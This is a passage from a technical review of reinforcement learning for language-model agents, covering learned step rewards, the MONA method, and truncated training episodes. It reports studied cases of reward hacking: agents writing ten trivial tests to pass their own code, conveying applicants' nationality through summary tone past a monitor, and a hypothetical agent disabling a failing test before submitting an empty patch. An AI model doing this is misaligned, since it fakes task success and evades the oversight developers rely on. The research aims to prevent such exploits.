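The full method reached 83.6% on ALFWorld, compared with 79.1% for the best competing method in the paper. It reached 80.6% without the importance weights, and 82.1% with scores for single turns instead of segments. The gain from segments is about two tasks if the test set had the usual 134 tasks. Lu and colleagues list Choudhury's method at 73.9%, but that figure matches its first round of training, and it reached 88.1% by the third.

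Neither experiment measures reward hacking. BEACON and GRPO both trained on the environment's true reward, so neither had a learned reward to exploit. HISR uses a learned reward, but its main results cover only task performance. Agents could perform better at the end even if they exploited the reward somewhat during training, so these results can't establish that segment scores are harder to exploit than a single learned score at the end.

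### Optimizing a learned score for each turn

Choudhury's experiments do measure exploitation, and their design is close to that of MBPO with one-step rollouts. Each round has three stages:

1. The current policy attempts tasks in the real environment and collects 10,000 trajectories.
2. A scoring model learns to predict the later return from each action in these trajectories.
3. The policy practises single turns that start from the recorded histories. The scorer ranks alternative responses, and training favors the better ones while penalizing the policy for moving too far from its previous version.

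In the last stage, the policy takes one step from a situation that really occurred, and a learned estimate replaces running the rest of the task. This stage uses no simulated observations, so the only learned part is the score. The penalty limits how far the policy shifts, and refitting the scorer in the next round lets it learn from the new policy's behavior.

Over three rounds on ALFWorld, the success rate of a model with 3 billion parameters rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1%. Within each round, though, success eventually stopped rising, which Choudhury attributes to the policy exploiting the scorer outside the range of its training data. In one longer run, success fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps, while the process reward on validation tasks kept rising.

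This is exploitation by the standard used for world models, since the measured reward rose as real performance fell. It happened even though the policy optimized only one step at a time from real states. The result comes from a single training curve on a text game, but it is strong evidence that short steps from real states are not enough to protect a learned reward. Short steps remove accumulated errors in a simulated state, which this system didn't have.

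An ensemble of scorers did not reveal the problem either. Choudhury trained several on different parts of the data, and all of their scores kept rising, apparently because the scorers shared the error that the policy was exploiting.

Xi and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence, from search with a fixed policy. At each turn, the search generates several possible actions, scores them, and keeps the best few. On WebShop, with a 3-billion-parameter policy, they widened the search twice. Success with their scorer rose from 61.0% to 72.5% and then to 76.0%. With a scorer trained only on promise, success rose from 50.5% to 59.0%, then fell to 54.5%. With a model trained to predict the final outcome, success also fell in the widest search, from 59.0% to 57.0%.

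More selection can thus make a weaker scorer's errors more harmful, and training the scorer on progress as well as promise seems to help. But the outcome model was at a disadvantage, because it was trained on complete trajectories and the search used it to rank unfinished ones. Search also leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so the policy can't learn to make more of the mistakes that the scorer rates highly.

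Testing whether step scores reduce exploitation would require training the same agent twice against the same learned judge, once with a score for every step and once with a single score at the end. The version with lower true success at the same measured reward would be the easier one to exploit. Choudhury has no matching run with a learned outcome score, and Cheng and colleagues compare their process rewards only with verified answers.

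## Does rewarding each step in isolation prevent multi-step reward hacking?

Rewarding each step in isolation can prevent exploits that an agent has to set up in advance, as long as the score for a step doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. The main evidence comes from Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind. They released it in January 2025 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year.

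MONA scores every step, as other process rewards do, but credits each action only with its own score. Limiting credit this way can lower performance, as BEACON's results on ALFWorld showed, because the agent ignores the later effects of its actions. MONA tries to avoid this by having an overseer judge those effects in advance.

### Exploits that need one step or several

Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. In *single-step reward hacking*, the agent takes one undesired action and gets a high reward for it. For example, a chatbot might tell users what they want to hear, or a coding agent might submit a neat but useless patch to a judge that overrates neatness. In *multi-step reward hacking*, the agent gets a high return from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

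The bug-fixing agent could carry out a multi-step exploit by changing a configuration file at step 10 so that the test runner skips the failing test, and submitting an empty patch at step 50. The configuration change earns no reward by itself, and the empty patch would fail if the test still ran.

Multi-step exploits can be much harder to detect than single-step ones, partly because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones. A long sequence can also take the agent into situations that nobody understands well enough to judge.

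### Full episodes with one-step credit

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action a in state sᵢ is the one that maximizes

r(sᵢ, a) + E[γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … ]

where E is the average over everything that might happen up to the end of the task. MONA drops the later rewards and maximizes

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, which is often zero until the task is finished, and rᴬ is the *approval*, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model.

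The agent still runs every training episode to the end. Afterwards, the algorithm splits the recorded trajectory into single-step episodes, adds the overseer's approval to each one, and updates the policy as usual. Of the four quantities called "horizon", only the optimization horizon shrinks. The agent still practises late steps in the situations that its own earlier actions created. It can also learn to carry out long plans, because the overseer can approve steps that contribute to them.

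The invented scores below compare two choices the bug-fixing agent might make at step 10. The patch reward for honest debugging is 0.5 because the honest patch works half the time.

| | Debug the function | Disable the failing test |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for the action at step 10 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Average reward for the final patch | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Credit in ordinary training, without discounting | 1.2 | 1.4 |
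| Credit in MONA | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Ordinary training favors disabling the test even though the overseer scored it lower, whereas MONA favors debugging. MONA works here as long as the overseer finds the configuration change less useful than debugging, even if the overseer doesn't recognize the exploit.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe a longer-horizon version, which credits an action with the rewards of the next M steps plus an approval score for what follows. The approval score serves the same purpose as MBPO's critic, but the critic learns its estimate from rewards, while the overseer must forecast without seeing what the action led to.

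The rule against using observed consequences excludes many process rewards that developers already use, including Math-Shepherd's, because they come directly from outcomes. Approval can instead come from a hand-written rule, human ratings, a model trained to imitate such ratings, or a slower process such as a prediction market.

### What the agent has an incentive to influence

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about MONA's incentives using a causal influence diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that variable, to a reward that counts towards the action's credit. Roughly, this means the agent could get more credit by controlling the variable.

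In ordinary training, an action affects later states and, through them, later rewards. Because those rewards count toward the agent's objective, the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward. In MONA, only the current step's reward and approval count. The theorem states that the agent has a control incentive over that step's state, immediate reward and approval, but not over any later state or reward.

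Even when the theorem holds, the agent has an incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step. The theorem also requires the approval to be a forecast. If the overseer waits to see how the task turns out, the approval depends on later states, and the agent again has an incentive to influence them.

### Writing tests and then code

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same step rewards for both. Any difference between the two methods therefore comes from how far back through the episode training carries credit. Ordinary reinforcement learning still led to multi-step reward hacking in all three environments, so step rewards alone did not prevent it.

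In the test-driven development environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model gets a short Python problem. In the first step it writes ten tests for the problem, and in the second it writes a program to pass them. A frozen copy of the model rates the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions don't mention how much of the problem the tests cover. The program's reward is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus a penalty for length. The researchers also checked each program against high-quality tests that were not used in training.

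The researchers trained ten agents with each method. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents were writing the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, one agent wrote ten copies of a test whose list was already in order, then a program that returned its input unchanged. The ordinary agents had a high measured return, but their programs did badly on the separate tests. The MONA agents had a lower measured return and wrote better programs. Agents trained with either method tried multi-step exploits at some point, but only ordinary training reinforced those exploits.

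Like short rollouts in world models, MONA reduced the gap between measured and true performance while improving true performance, so the agent wasn't safer merely because it was less capable.

The weighting of the rewards made the exploit attractive in ordinary training. The rating for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program, so passing one more of the ten tests raised the total reward as much as going from the worst possible rating to the best. The weighting matters much less in MONA, where no action is credited with both rewards.

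It is less obvious why the MONA agents didn't write trivial tests too. A trivial test can be correct, and the rater was told to assess only correctness. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, said in an interview with Filan (2025) that the model had no initial tendency to write trivial tests and that MONA put no pressure on it to start. He also thought that the rater slightly favored comprehensive tests despite its instructions, and that this was probably the main reason. The team did not run a version that rewarded only correctness.

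MONA's success here therefore depended partly on the rater. Removing later credit took away the advantage of trivial tests, but something else had to make better tests score higher, or at least be the model's default. Lindner argues that human overseers would resemble the rater, because they would find ten identical tests odd even if they couldn't say what was wrong with them.

The agent's prompt also told it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. Without this instruction, the model was already so good at these problems that MONA training would have taught it nothing new. Ordinary training led to the exploit even without the instruction.

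### Loan decisions

The loan environment also has two steps. The agent summarizes a synthetic loan application, then accepts or rejects the loan using only its summary. A monitor penalizes summaries that refer to the applicant's nationality. The agent's decision earns 1 if it matches the label in the data and −1 otherwise.

The researchers deliberately biased the labels. The applicant's nationality predicts the label every time, while income minus expenses predicts it 70% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average a reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per decision.

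In five runs, the ordinary agents scored above 0.4 while avoiding almost all penalties from the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agents' accuracy dropped sharply, which shows that nationality was influencing their decisions. The agents had learned to convey it through the tone of the summary. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect their results.

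The monitor contributed little to this outcome. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agents still conveyed nationality without mentioning it. The researchers think this happened because the model tended not to mention nationality even before training.

The task was also easy for an agent that got no credit for writing useful summaries. When Filan asked why the summaries were good enough to support decent decisions, Lindner pointed out that each application had only five to ten relevant facts and that nothing limited the summary's length, so the agent could repeat the facts. On a longer task, an overseer might have to judge which information the later steps will need.

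### A camera in a gridworld

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, has longer episodes and lets the researchers vary the optimization horizon. An agent on a four-by-four grid gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move, with a limit of 50 moves. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

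The researchers calculated approval as the future value of each state under a policy that performs the task as intended, then added random noise to simulate an overseer with poor foresight. With accurate approval and a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. As the approval became noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without any hacking.

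Choosing this horizon involves a trade-off similar to choosing k in MBPO. In both, a poor estimate of later value is a reason to look further ahead. The reason to stop sooner is the flawed reward in Camera Dropbox, whereas in MBPO it is errors in the world model.

Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, although it hacked less than with very noisy approval. The safe range of horizons also depended on the exploit. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent had to line up one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. This supports the idea that truncating credit prevents hacking when an exploit takes more steps to pay off than the horizon includes.

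The researchers also trained neural networks with a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and averaged ten runs of each method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, using their released data, that the ordinary agents finished with a hacking rate of 91.5% and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% for MONA.

MONA might have prevented hacking only by keeping the agent from discovering the exploit. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started some agents from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA trained this behavior away in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch, so it works even when the agent has already learned the exploit.

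### When approval comes from real outcomes

An overseer can improve its forecast by running the task forward. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan environment. They gave each summary to a frozen model, which made the decision, and used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval. The agent being trained still got credit for one step at a time, and the frozen model could not learn to cooperate with it.

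Reward hacking returned. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to accept or reject applicants according to nationality. Changing the nationality on an application again changed the results.

This differs from MBPO, where real experience corrects the learned model because, as the theory assumes, the real environment supplies the correct next state and reward. In the loan environment, the agent's view of events was already accurate, but the reward favored decisions that used nationality. Running the task forward measured that reward more accurately, so the approval favored those decisions too.

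Suppose an action leads to a measured reward of 1.0, of which 0.6 reflects real progress and 0.4 comes from an exploit. A rollout will give 1.0, while an overseer who doesn't foresee the exploit might predict 0.5 or 0.7. The overseer's forecast of the measured reward is less accurate, but the error doesn't give the action extra credit for the exploit. If the outcome were scored by a trustworthy measure, such as hidden tests that the agent can't influence, running the task forward could make the overseer's approval more accurate without crediting the exploit.

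A theoretical result in the MONA paper leads to the same conclusion. If the approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the measured reward. When the best way to earn that reward is an exploit, that policy uses the exploit, so MONA gives the same result as ordinary reinforcement learning.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

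| Source of the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | The agent can't learn plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent can't learn plans that the overseer doesn't understand |
| The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from an exploit |
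| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the resulting reward | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing an exploit |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent learns any exploit that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in the real environment | Training is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments with language models used the approach in the second row, and the frozen decision-maker is an example of the fourth. In the fifth row, an inaccurate simulator can make training safer, because training won't reward an exploit if the simulator lacks the feature the exploit needs. So the errors in dynamics that short rollouts are meant to limit can sometimes protect against errors in the reward.

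### Ngo's doubt about forecasts

Forecasts may be hard to separate from outcomes. To approve an action for its long-term effects, an overseer has to imagine them, and the imagined result can be as misleading as a real one. Richard Ngo made this argument against myopic training in 2020, and Filan raised it with Lindner. In Ngo's example, an AI system writes a book one paragraph at a time, and the overseer imagines a continuation that contains pro-AI propaganda. If the imagined propaganda persuades the overseer, or the overseer notices only that the book will sell, the overseer gives the opening paragraph high approval for its part in a manipulative plan.

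Lindner agrees that such a policy could be optimal under MONA, but thinks training is unlikely to find it. Training shifts a policy gradually toward actions that score slightly better than others. The first steps of an exploit usually look strange, and an overseer who doesn't see their purpose will rate them below ordinary work.

Filan replied with an admittedly unrealistic case in which gradual changes are enough to make MONA fail. Suppose an AI system designs chemicals and happens to produce one that makes people slightly woozy and agreeable. The overseer predicts that they will approve of the work after taking it, takes this as a good sign, and approves now. Each small increase in the drug's effect then earns a little more approval. Lindner agreed that MONA would fail here, because the future reward had leaked into the approval.

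The risk is therefore greatest when an overseer can predict that the agent will get a high reward but not how. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to approve the setup, and one who also foresees the method can reject it. Lindner expects this combination to be rare, because someone who can predict a plan's result will usually understand how the plan works. Filan suggested delegation as an exception. If an agent sets up a company or another program to pursue a goal, the overseer may reasonably expect it to succeed without knowing what methods it will use.

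This disagreement matters more as agents become more capable. An overseer needs detailed foresight to teach an agent long, difficult plans, and greater foresight also makes it easier to predict a reward that comes from an exploit. The experiments don't settle the question, because their tasks either had only two steps or used a tiny grid where the researchers could calculate the right approval.

Ngo also doubts that myopic training produces agents that think only about the next step. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model could pursue multi-step exploits for reasons unrelated to its reward, such as goals it acquired in earlier training. MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise add.

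### Exploits that remain and strategies that are lost

MONA doesn't prevent single-step exploits. In the test-driven environment, the agent can write good tests and then a program that hard-codes the expected answer to each one, an exploit that happens entirely within the coding step. Lindner told Filan that this happened sometimes, though more often in ordinary training, and that the team used the length penalty to discourage it. The penalty probably strengthened the incentive for the multi-step exploit, since returning a list unchanged takes less code than sorting it.

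Farquhar and colleagues argue that moving the problem into single steps is still progress, because an agent has fewer ways to mislead the overseer in one step than in ten. How much this helps depends on step size. The bug-fixing agent could fit a whole exploit into one tool call by running a script that disables a test, writes a fake patch and submits it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. As a rough illustration, Lindner described to Filan an agent that works for an hour before someone judges its approach, rather than for a day before someone judges the result.

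Restricting the agent to plans that the overseer can appreciate also excludes some good ones. Farquhar and colleagues cite "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder, so an agent trained on their approval might never have learned it. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example exaggerates the loss, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He thinks some of the new openings that Go programs discovered are better examples, since people may need to look about ten moves ahead to see why they work.

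People can often recognize a good idea they would not have had themselves, so an agent trained on approval can still surpass its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove a simple version of this. Suppose the approval for each action is the future reward an expert would earn by taking over afterwards. The agent then chooses the action that would be best if the expert did the rest. An agent that does this at every step earns at least as much measured reward as the expert.

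An agent can also find a multi-step exploit by accident. If the early steps score well for some other reason, MONA will reinforce them, and the agent can collect the rest of the reward once it reaches the later steps. For the same reason, a shorter horizon isn't always safer or less rewarding. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the best possible return, and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They still expect accidental exploits to be much less dangerous than ones that training optimizes for.

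Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they judged that the harm from reward hacking was still limited and that developers could usually detect an exploit and correct the reward. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first, except when a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

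### Follow-up experiments

Ordinary training produced multi-step hacking in all three published environments, but not in an auction environment the researchers also tried. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected them to learn to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but always returned to normal bidding, so the experiment could not show whether MONA would have prevented collusion. Farquhar and colleagues call the result inconclusive and blame the training setup.

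Lindner told Filan in June 2025 that the team had hoped to demonstrate MONA on realistic tasks but had not managed to. When the project began, language-model agents were too weak at multi-step tasks for reinforcement learning to improve them much. He thought this had probably become easier by the time of the interview, and he considered a realistic demonstration the most important next step.

Heath, an independent researcher, studied how to produce approval, again using Camera Dropbox, and replaced the exact approval with two trained classifiers. One predicts the probability that an action belongs to the intended behavior, the other that it belongs to the exploit, and the approval is the difference between the two probabilities. This is closer to what a developer would have in practice, since nobody can calculate the correct approval for a real software task.

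None of the agents trained with learned approval returned to frequent hacking. The best one never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original PPO experiments, and Heath attributes the low success rate to insufficient training. An agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole is unlikely to complete the longer sequence the exploit requires, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath compared MONA with ordinary training using the original team's released results, so the comparison confirms what is in those data but doesn't independently replicate the experiment.

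## What happens when training episodes are cut short?

Cutting an episode short leaves training without a result for the rest of the task, so the developer has to choose a value for the unfinished part. That choice largely decides what the agent learns. MONA avoids the choice by letting every episode run to its end and limiting only how far back rewards are credited to earlier actions. Developers more often limit the episode itself, usually to save computing time or keep training stable.

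### Ending and stopping

An episode *terminates* when it reaches an end that is part of the task. The bug-fixing agent's episode terminates when it submits a patch, whether or not the patch works. Truncation happens when something outside the task stops the episode, and a cap on tool calls is usually an outside limit of this kind.

A time limit can cause either one. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, separate limits that are part of the task from limits that only make training easier. If the deployed agent will have 30 calls per bug, running out is a failure. The agent should also be able to see how many calls remain, because a half-finished repair is worth less with two calls left than with twenty. If the limit exists only in training, the repair could have continued past the cutoff, so Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping from the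 last state, which they call *partial-episode bootstrapping*. They report that it can improve performance significantly.

Gym, a standard interface between learning algorithms and environments, used to send the same "done" signal whether an episode had ended naturally or been cut short, and it recorded the cause in a separate field. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, many implementations ignored that field and treated every stop as a natural ending. An algorithm that bootstraps then assigns zero future value to the last state before a cut, even though the episode could have continued.

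The same mistake is easy to make with language-model agents. The agent in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* had more turns in evaluation than in training, so the training limit was not part of the task. Scoring an attempt zero for reaching that limit would be wrong if the attempt could have succeeded with the extra turns.

### Three values for an unfinished repair

A developer can give unfinished work zero reward, bootstrap from a learned value estimate, or have a judge score the work done so far. The table uses invented figures for three attempts to fix a bug under a 30-call limit.

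| | Quick patch, submitted at call 20 | Careful diagnosis, unfinished at call 30 | Showy rewrite, unfinished at call 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of success if allowed to finish | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average reward if unfinished work counts as zero | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average reward with an accurate value estimate | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average reward with a judge that likes visible progress | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

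The simplest choice is to give an episode that is cut short a reward of zero. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) does this when an agent reaches its step limit without completing the task. Zero is also the easy default for GRPO, which has no critic to estimate what the agent would have earned had it continued. This favors quick patches, because submitting anything with some chance of passing earns more on average than work that would have succeeded only after the cutoff. The agent may respond by working more efficiently, or it may skip reproducing a bug before it edits the code.

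Scoring unfinished attempts as zero keeps them from being overrated, which helps when exploitation is a concern. But the limit may rule out the honest solution before it rules out the exploit. Suppose an exploit takes 12 calls and an honest repair takes 50. With a limit of 30, every honest attempt scores zero and only the exploit can be reinforced. A limit of 10 would block the exploit, but the agent could never fix the bug either. Thaman found that agents exploited tasks more often when the honest solution took longer, and a tight limit also encourages exploitation.

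Bootstrapping is the best option if the value estimate can be trusted, because an accurate estimate ranks the three attempts correctly. But the estimate is hard to trust because it covers steps that training never ran.

A judge of partial work has the same problem, since it has to estimate how useful a diagnosis will be. The judge in the table scores the visible work and gives the rewrite a higher score. An agent that is shown how many calls remain could learn to tidy its files just before the cutoff. Judging partial work becomes attractive when tasks are so long that few attempts finish. *KLong* (2026), which trains agents on tasks that exceed normal time limits, combines gradually extended timeouts with automatically constructed scoring rubrics. A rubric can give partial credit, but that credit is another learned score that the agent can exploit.

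### When nothing corrects the last value

Cutting rollouts short can ruin training even if every simulated step is correct. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned world model with the true dynamics in offline methods. These methods use a critic and k-step rollouts, like MBPO, but start the rollouts from a fixed dataset.

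The problem lies in how the critic learns. For each transition from state s to state s′, it updates its value estimate Q towards the reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

The update changes the estimate for s and relies on the estimate for s′. The last state of a rollout appears only as s′. This is often harmless because the same state appears earlier in another rollout and gets updated there. But some states lie exactly k steps from the nearest starting state, so no policy can reach them sooner. Sims and colleagues call these *edge-of-reach* states. The critic uses their values in its targets but never corrects them. Since the policy chooses the actions with the highest estimates, it moves towards edge-of-reach states whose values the critic overestimates, and the overestimates then spread to earlier states.

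To isolate the effect, Sims and colleagues built a simple task in which a point moves around a plane and each action is added to its position. The full task lasted 30 steps, but they cut the rollouts to 10. Performance improved for about 25 epochs. The policy then began moving towards "edge-of-reach" states, whose values the critic had never learned, and was reaching them after about 160 epochs. Value estimates grew without limit, and the final policy moved towards an arbitrary edge state regardless of reward. Learning worked again when the researchers inserted the correct values at the edge-of-reach states alone, which affected only 0.4% of states over training.

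The same thing happened on standard robot benchmarks. With a perfect model, the uncertainty penalty that these methods usually apply drops to zero. The table shows how MOBILE, a leading method, scored with the learned model and with the true one. The last column shows the scores of RAVL, the method Sims and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
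|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

A better model made the agent much worse on two of the three. Sims and colleagues explain that the uncertainty penalty had been lowering the value of edge states by accident, because the model tends to be uncertain far from the data, where edge states also tend to lie. RAVL instead lowers these values directly, by training several critics and using the lowest estimate for the next state. This works because the critics' estimates differ most for states they have never updated.

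The researchers also checked whether the agent could have been exploiting the learned model's rewards. Those rewards stayed below 10 per step, but they would have had to be around 10⁸ to explain the value estimates, so the policy was exploiting the critic instead.

These experiments use offline training on benchmarks where learned models are already very accurate, which makes the edge effect look as large as possible. MBPO is less susceptible because it keeps collecting real experience, so a state at the edge in one round can become a starting state in the next. Still, shortening any rollout makes training depend less on the learned model and more on the estimated value of the last state.

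For the bug-fixing agent, this could happen even with a real machine and a perfect reward. Suppose every episode starts at the bug report and stops at call 30, and a critic estimates the value of the last state. Some states, such as the end of a large rewrite, may take all 30 calls to reach. The agent never acts from them in training, so if the critic overrates them, no later test failure will correct it, and the agent would learn to start large rewrites. Letting some episodes run until the agent submits a patch would allow test failures to correct the critic.

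Cutting episodes short can remove information that better estimates can't recover. Nidadala and Guthi prove this for offline training on fixed-length segments. For example, if an edit causes a failure 30 calls later, no 20-call segment contains both.

### Budgets that grow during training

The most common way to use short episodes with agents is to start with a low limit on interactions per episode and raise it during training. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls its version ScalingInter-RL. Early in training, the low limit makes the agent practise basic skills on tasks it can finish quickly. Later, higher limits let it explore and attempt harder tasks. The environment gives one outcome reward between 0 and 1 at the end of each episode.

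The schedule is mainly meant to keep training stable. Zhang, Meng and colleagues report that, during the development of ScalingInter-RL, training with a large budget from the start soon collapsed, with the agent falling into redundant reasoning and unproductive actions. Open models trained with the schedule and the surrounding software improved by 33.65 points on average, and matched or beat commercial models on 27 tasks. The 33.65-point figure compares models before and after training, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the growing budget.

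Xi and colleagues do mention shortcuts, but they expect longer budgets later in training to help the agent overcome them. On this view, short episodes encourage shortcuts, which fits the table above, where a tight limit favored the quick patch. This is the opposite of what happens in a world model, where short rollouts are protective.

Longer training horizons can also cause failures, by teaching an agent to keep going when it should stop. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained at horizons from 4K to 16K on command-line tasks. The 4K agent tended to give up too early, and the 16K agent tended to continue too long. On one text-editing task, the 8K agent succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts with an average of 13.0 rounds of interaction, while the 16K agent succeeded in 3 of 8 with 23.1. Eight attempts are too few to measure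 the difference precisely. On a web-scraping task, the 16K agent often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting issue, and then broke the script while trying to fix it.

### Setting the budget from successful runs

ScalingInter-RL raises the step limit on a schedule fixed in advance, whether or not the agent can use the extra steps. Elastic Horizon sets the limit based on the agent's own results. Zhang and colleagues first trained agents with different fixed limits on AppWorld, the set of simulated applications, and on BFCL, a benchmark of tool use. Success rose with the limit up to a point and then leveled off, although training kept requiring more compute.

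Their controller tries to keep the limit near that point. It stores the lengths of recent successful trajectories and finds the 90th percentile, the length within which 90% of them finished. It adds some headroom, written Δ, and moves the current limit K part of the way towards the result:

new K = (1 − α)K + α(90th percentile + Δ)

Suppose the limit is 50, the 90th percentile is 22, Δ = 5 and α = 0.1. The target is then 27 and the next limit is 47.7. If successful trajectories stay the same length, the limit gradually settles at 27. Headroom matters most when the limit starts too low. No successful trajectory can be longer than the current limit, so without headroom the controller could not raise the limit to test whether more steps would help.

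In the experiments, the limit settled on the flat part of the curve whether it started at 10 or 50. The method had the best success rates with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters and used up to 25% fewer trajectory tokens per training step on AppWorld.

If the judge can be exploited, the same controller could make exploitation worse, because it counts any rewarded trajectory as a success, including one that exploited the judge. Suppose an exploit takes 6 calls and honest repairs take 20 to 40. Once exploits make up more than nine tenths of the rewarded trajectories, the 90th percentile falls to 6 calls and the target to 11. Honest repairs then run out of budget and score zero, which further discourages the agent from attempting them. A minimum limit of 40 calls would prevent this, but the developer would have to know how long honest work takes. The published results cover success and cost,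 so they don't show whether this problem occurs.

### Cuts that save computing time

Developers also truncate episodes because uneven lengths waste hardware. When one attempt takes 20 turns and another takes 400, the processors that finish early have to wait. *Verlog*, a training framework for long tasks, reduces this waiting by stopping episodes early. The *Verlog blogpost* explains that each training batch has a fixed number of turns, and a value estimate replaces the final reward when an episode is incomplete. Pardo and colleagues recommend this substitution when the limit exists only in training.

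*Verlog* trained agents on two sets of grid puzzles and Crafter, a survival game, with episodes of more than 400 turns. The agents outperformed leading language models that had no training on these tasks. They also outperformed versions of *Verlog* that lacked either its adjustable memory or its separate discounting of turns and tokens. Those comparisons support the two components, but they don't test the value estimate at the point where an episode is cut short. *Verlog* trains the critic in advance, which should reduce bad estimates early on but wouldn't correct estimates for states that appear only at the end of truncated episodes.

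In *distillation*, where a student model learns from a stronger teacher, a developer can cut a rollout short without estimating the value of the rest. The student writes its own solution, and each token gets a score that compares the teacher's probability for that token with the student's. So a rollout stopped after a tenth of its length still has a score for every token in it.

Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, argue that the late scores are also less reliable. The teacher gives good guidance on text like its own, and a student that differs from it drifts further away as it writes. They analyze what happens when a token gets credit for its own score and all later ones. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation proportional to its position k, the expected squared error in the first token's credit is proportional to

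1² + 2² + … + T²

This sum is 42,925 for T = 50 and 385 for T = 10. The steady growth in noise is an assumption, but this argument is the closest in this group of methods to the one for short rollouts, because the learned evaluator becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from familiar text.

The main experiments credit each token only with its own score, so the differences below come from rollout length. Accuracy is averaged over three sets of mathematics competition problems, and the student models wrote complete solutions in the tests.

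| Training rollouts | First student: accuracy | Training time | Second student: accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full length | 54.8% | 29.7 hours | 73.0% | 39.6 hours |
| 50% | 55.1% | 18.1 hours | 73.7% | 20.0 hours |
| 25% | 55.0% | 10.2 hours | 73.9% | 10.4 hours |
| 10% | 53.3% | 5.3 hours | 74.1% | 5.2 hours |
| Growing | 55.1% | 10.1 hours | 73.5% | 10.0 hours |

The cuts saved a lot of time and hardly changed accuracy. Accuracy measures performance independently of the teacher's scores, so a student that exploited the teacher during full-length training should have lost accuracy. Neither student did badly enough to suggest this, so there was little exploitation for truncation to prevent. The result also may not carry over to agents, because the first tenth of a mathematical solution already contains reasoning like the rest, whereas the bug-fixing agent's first five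 calls mostly open files.

### Shorter tasks instead of shorter episodes

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that length itself makes training harder. The researchers constructed tasks with the same rules and kind of reasoning that differed only in how many actions a solution takes. Training became severely unstable on the longer versions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding a successful sequence of actions and of working out which actions mattered.

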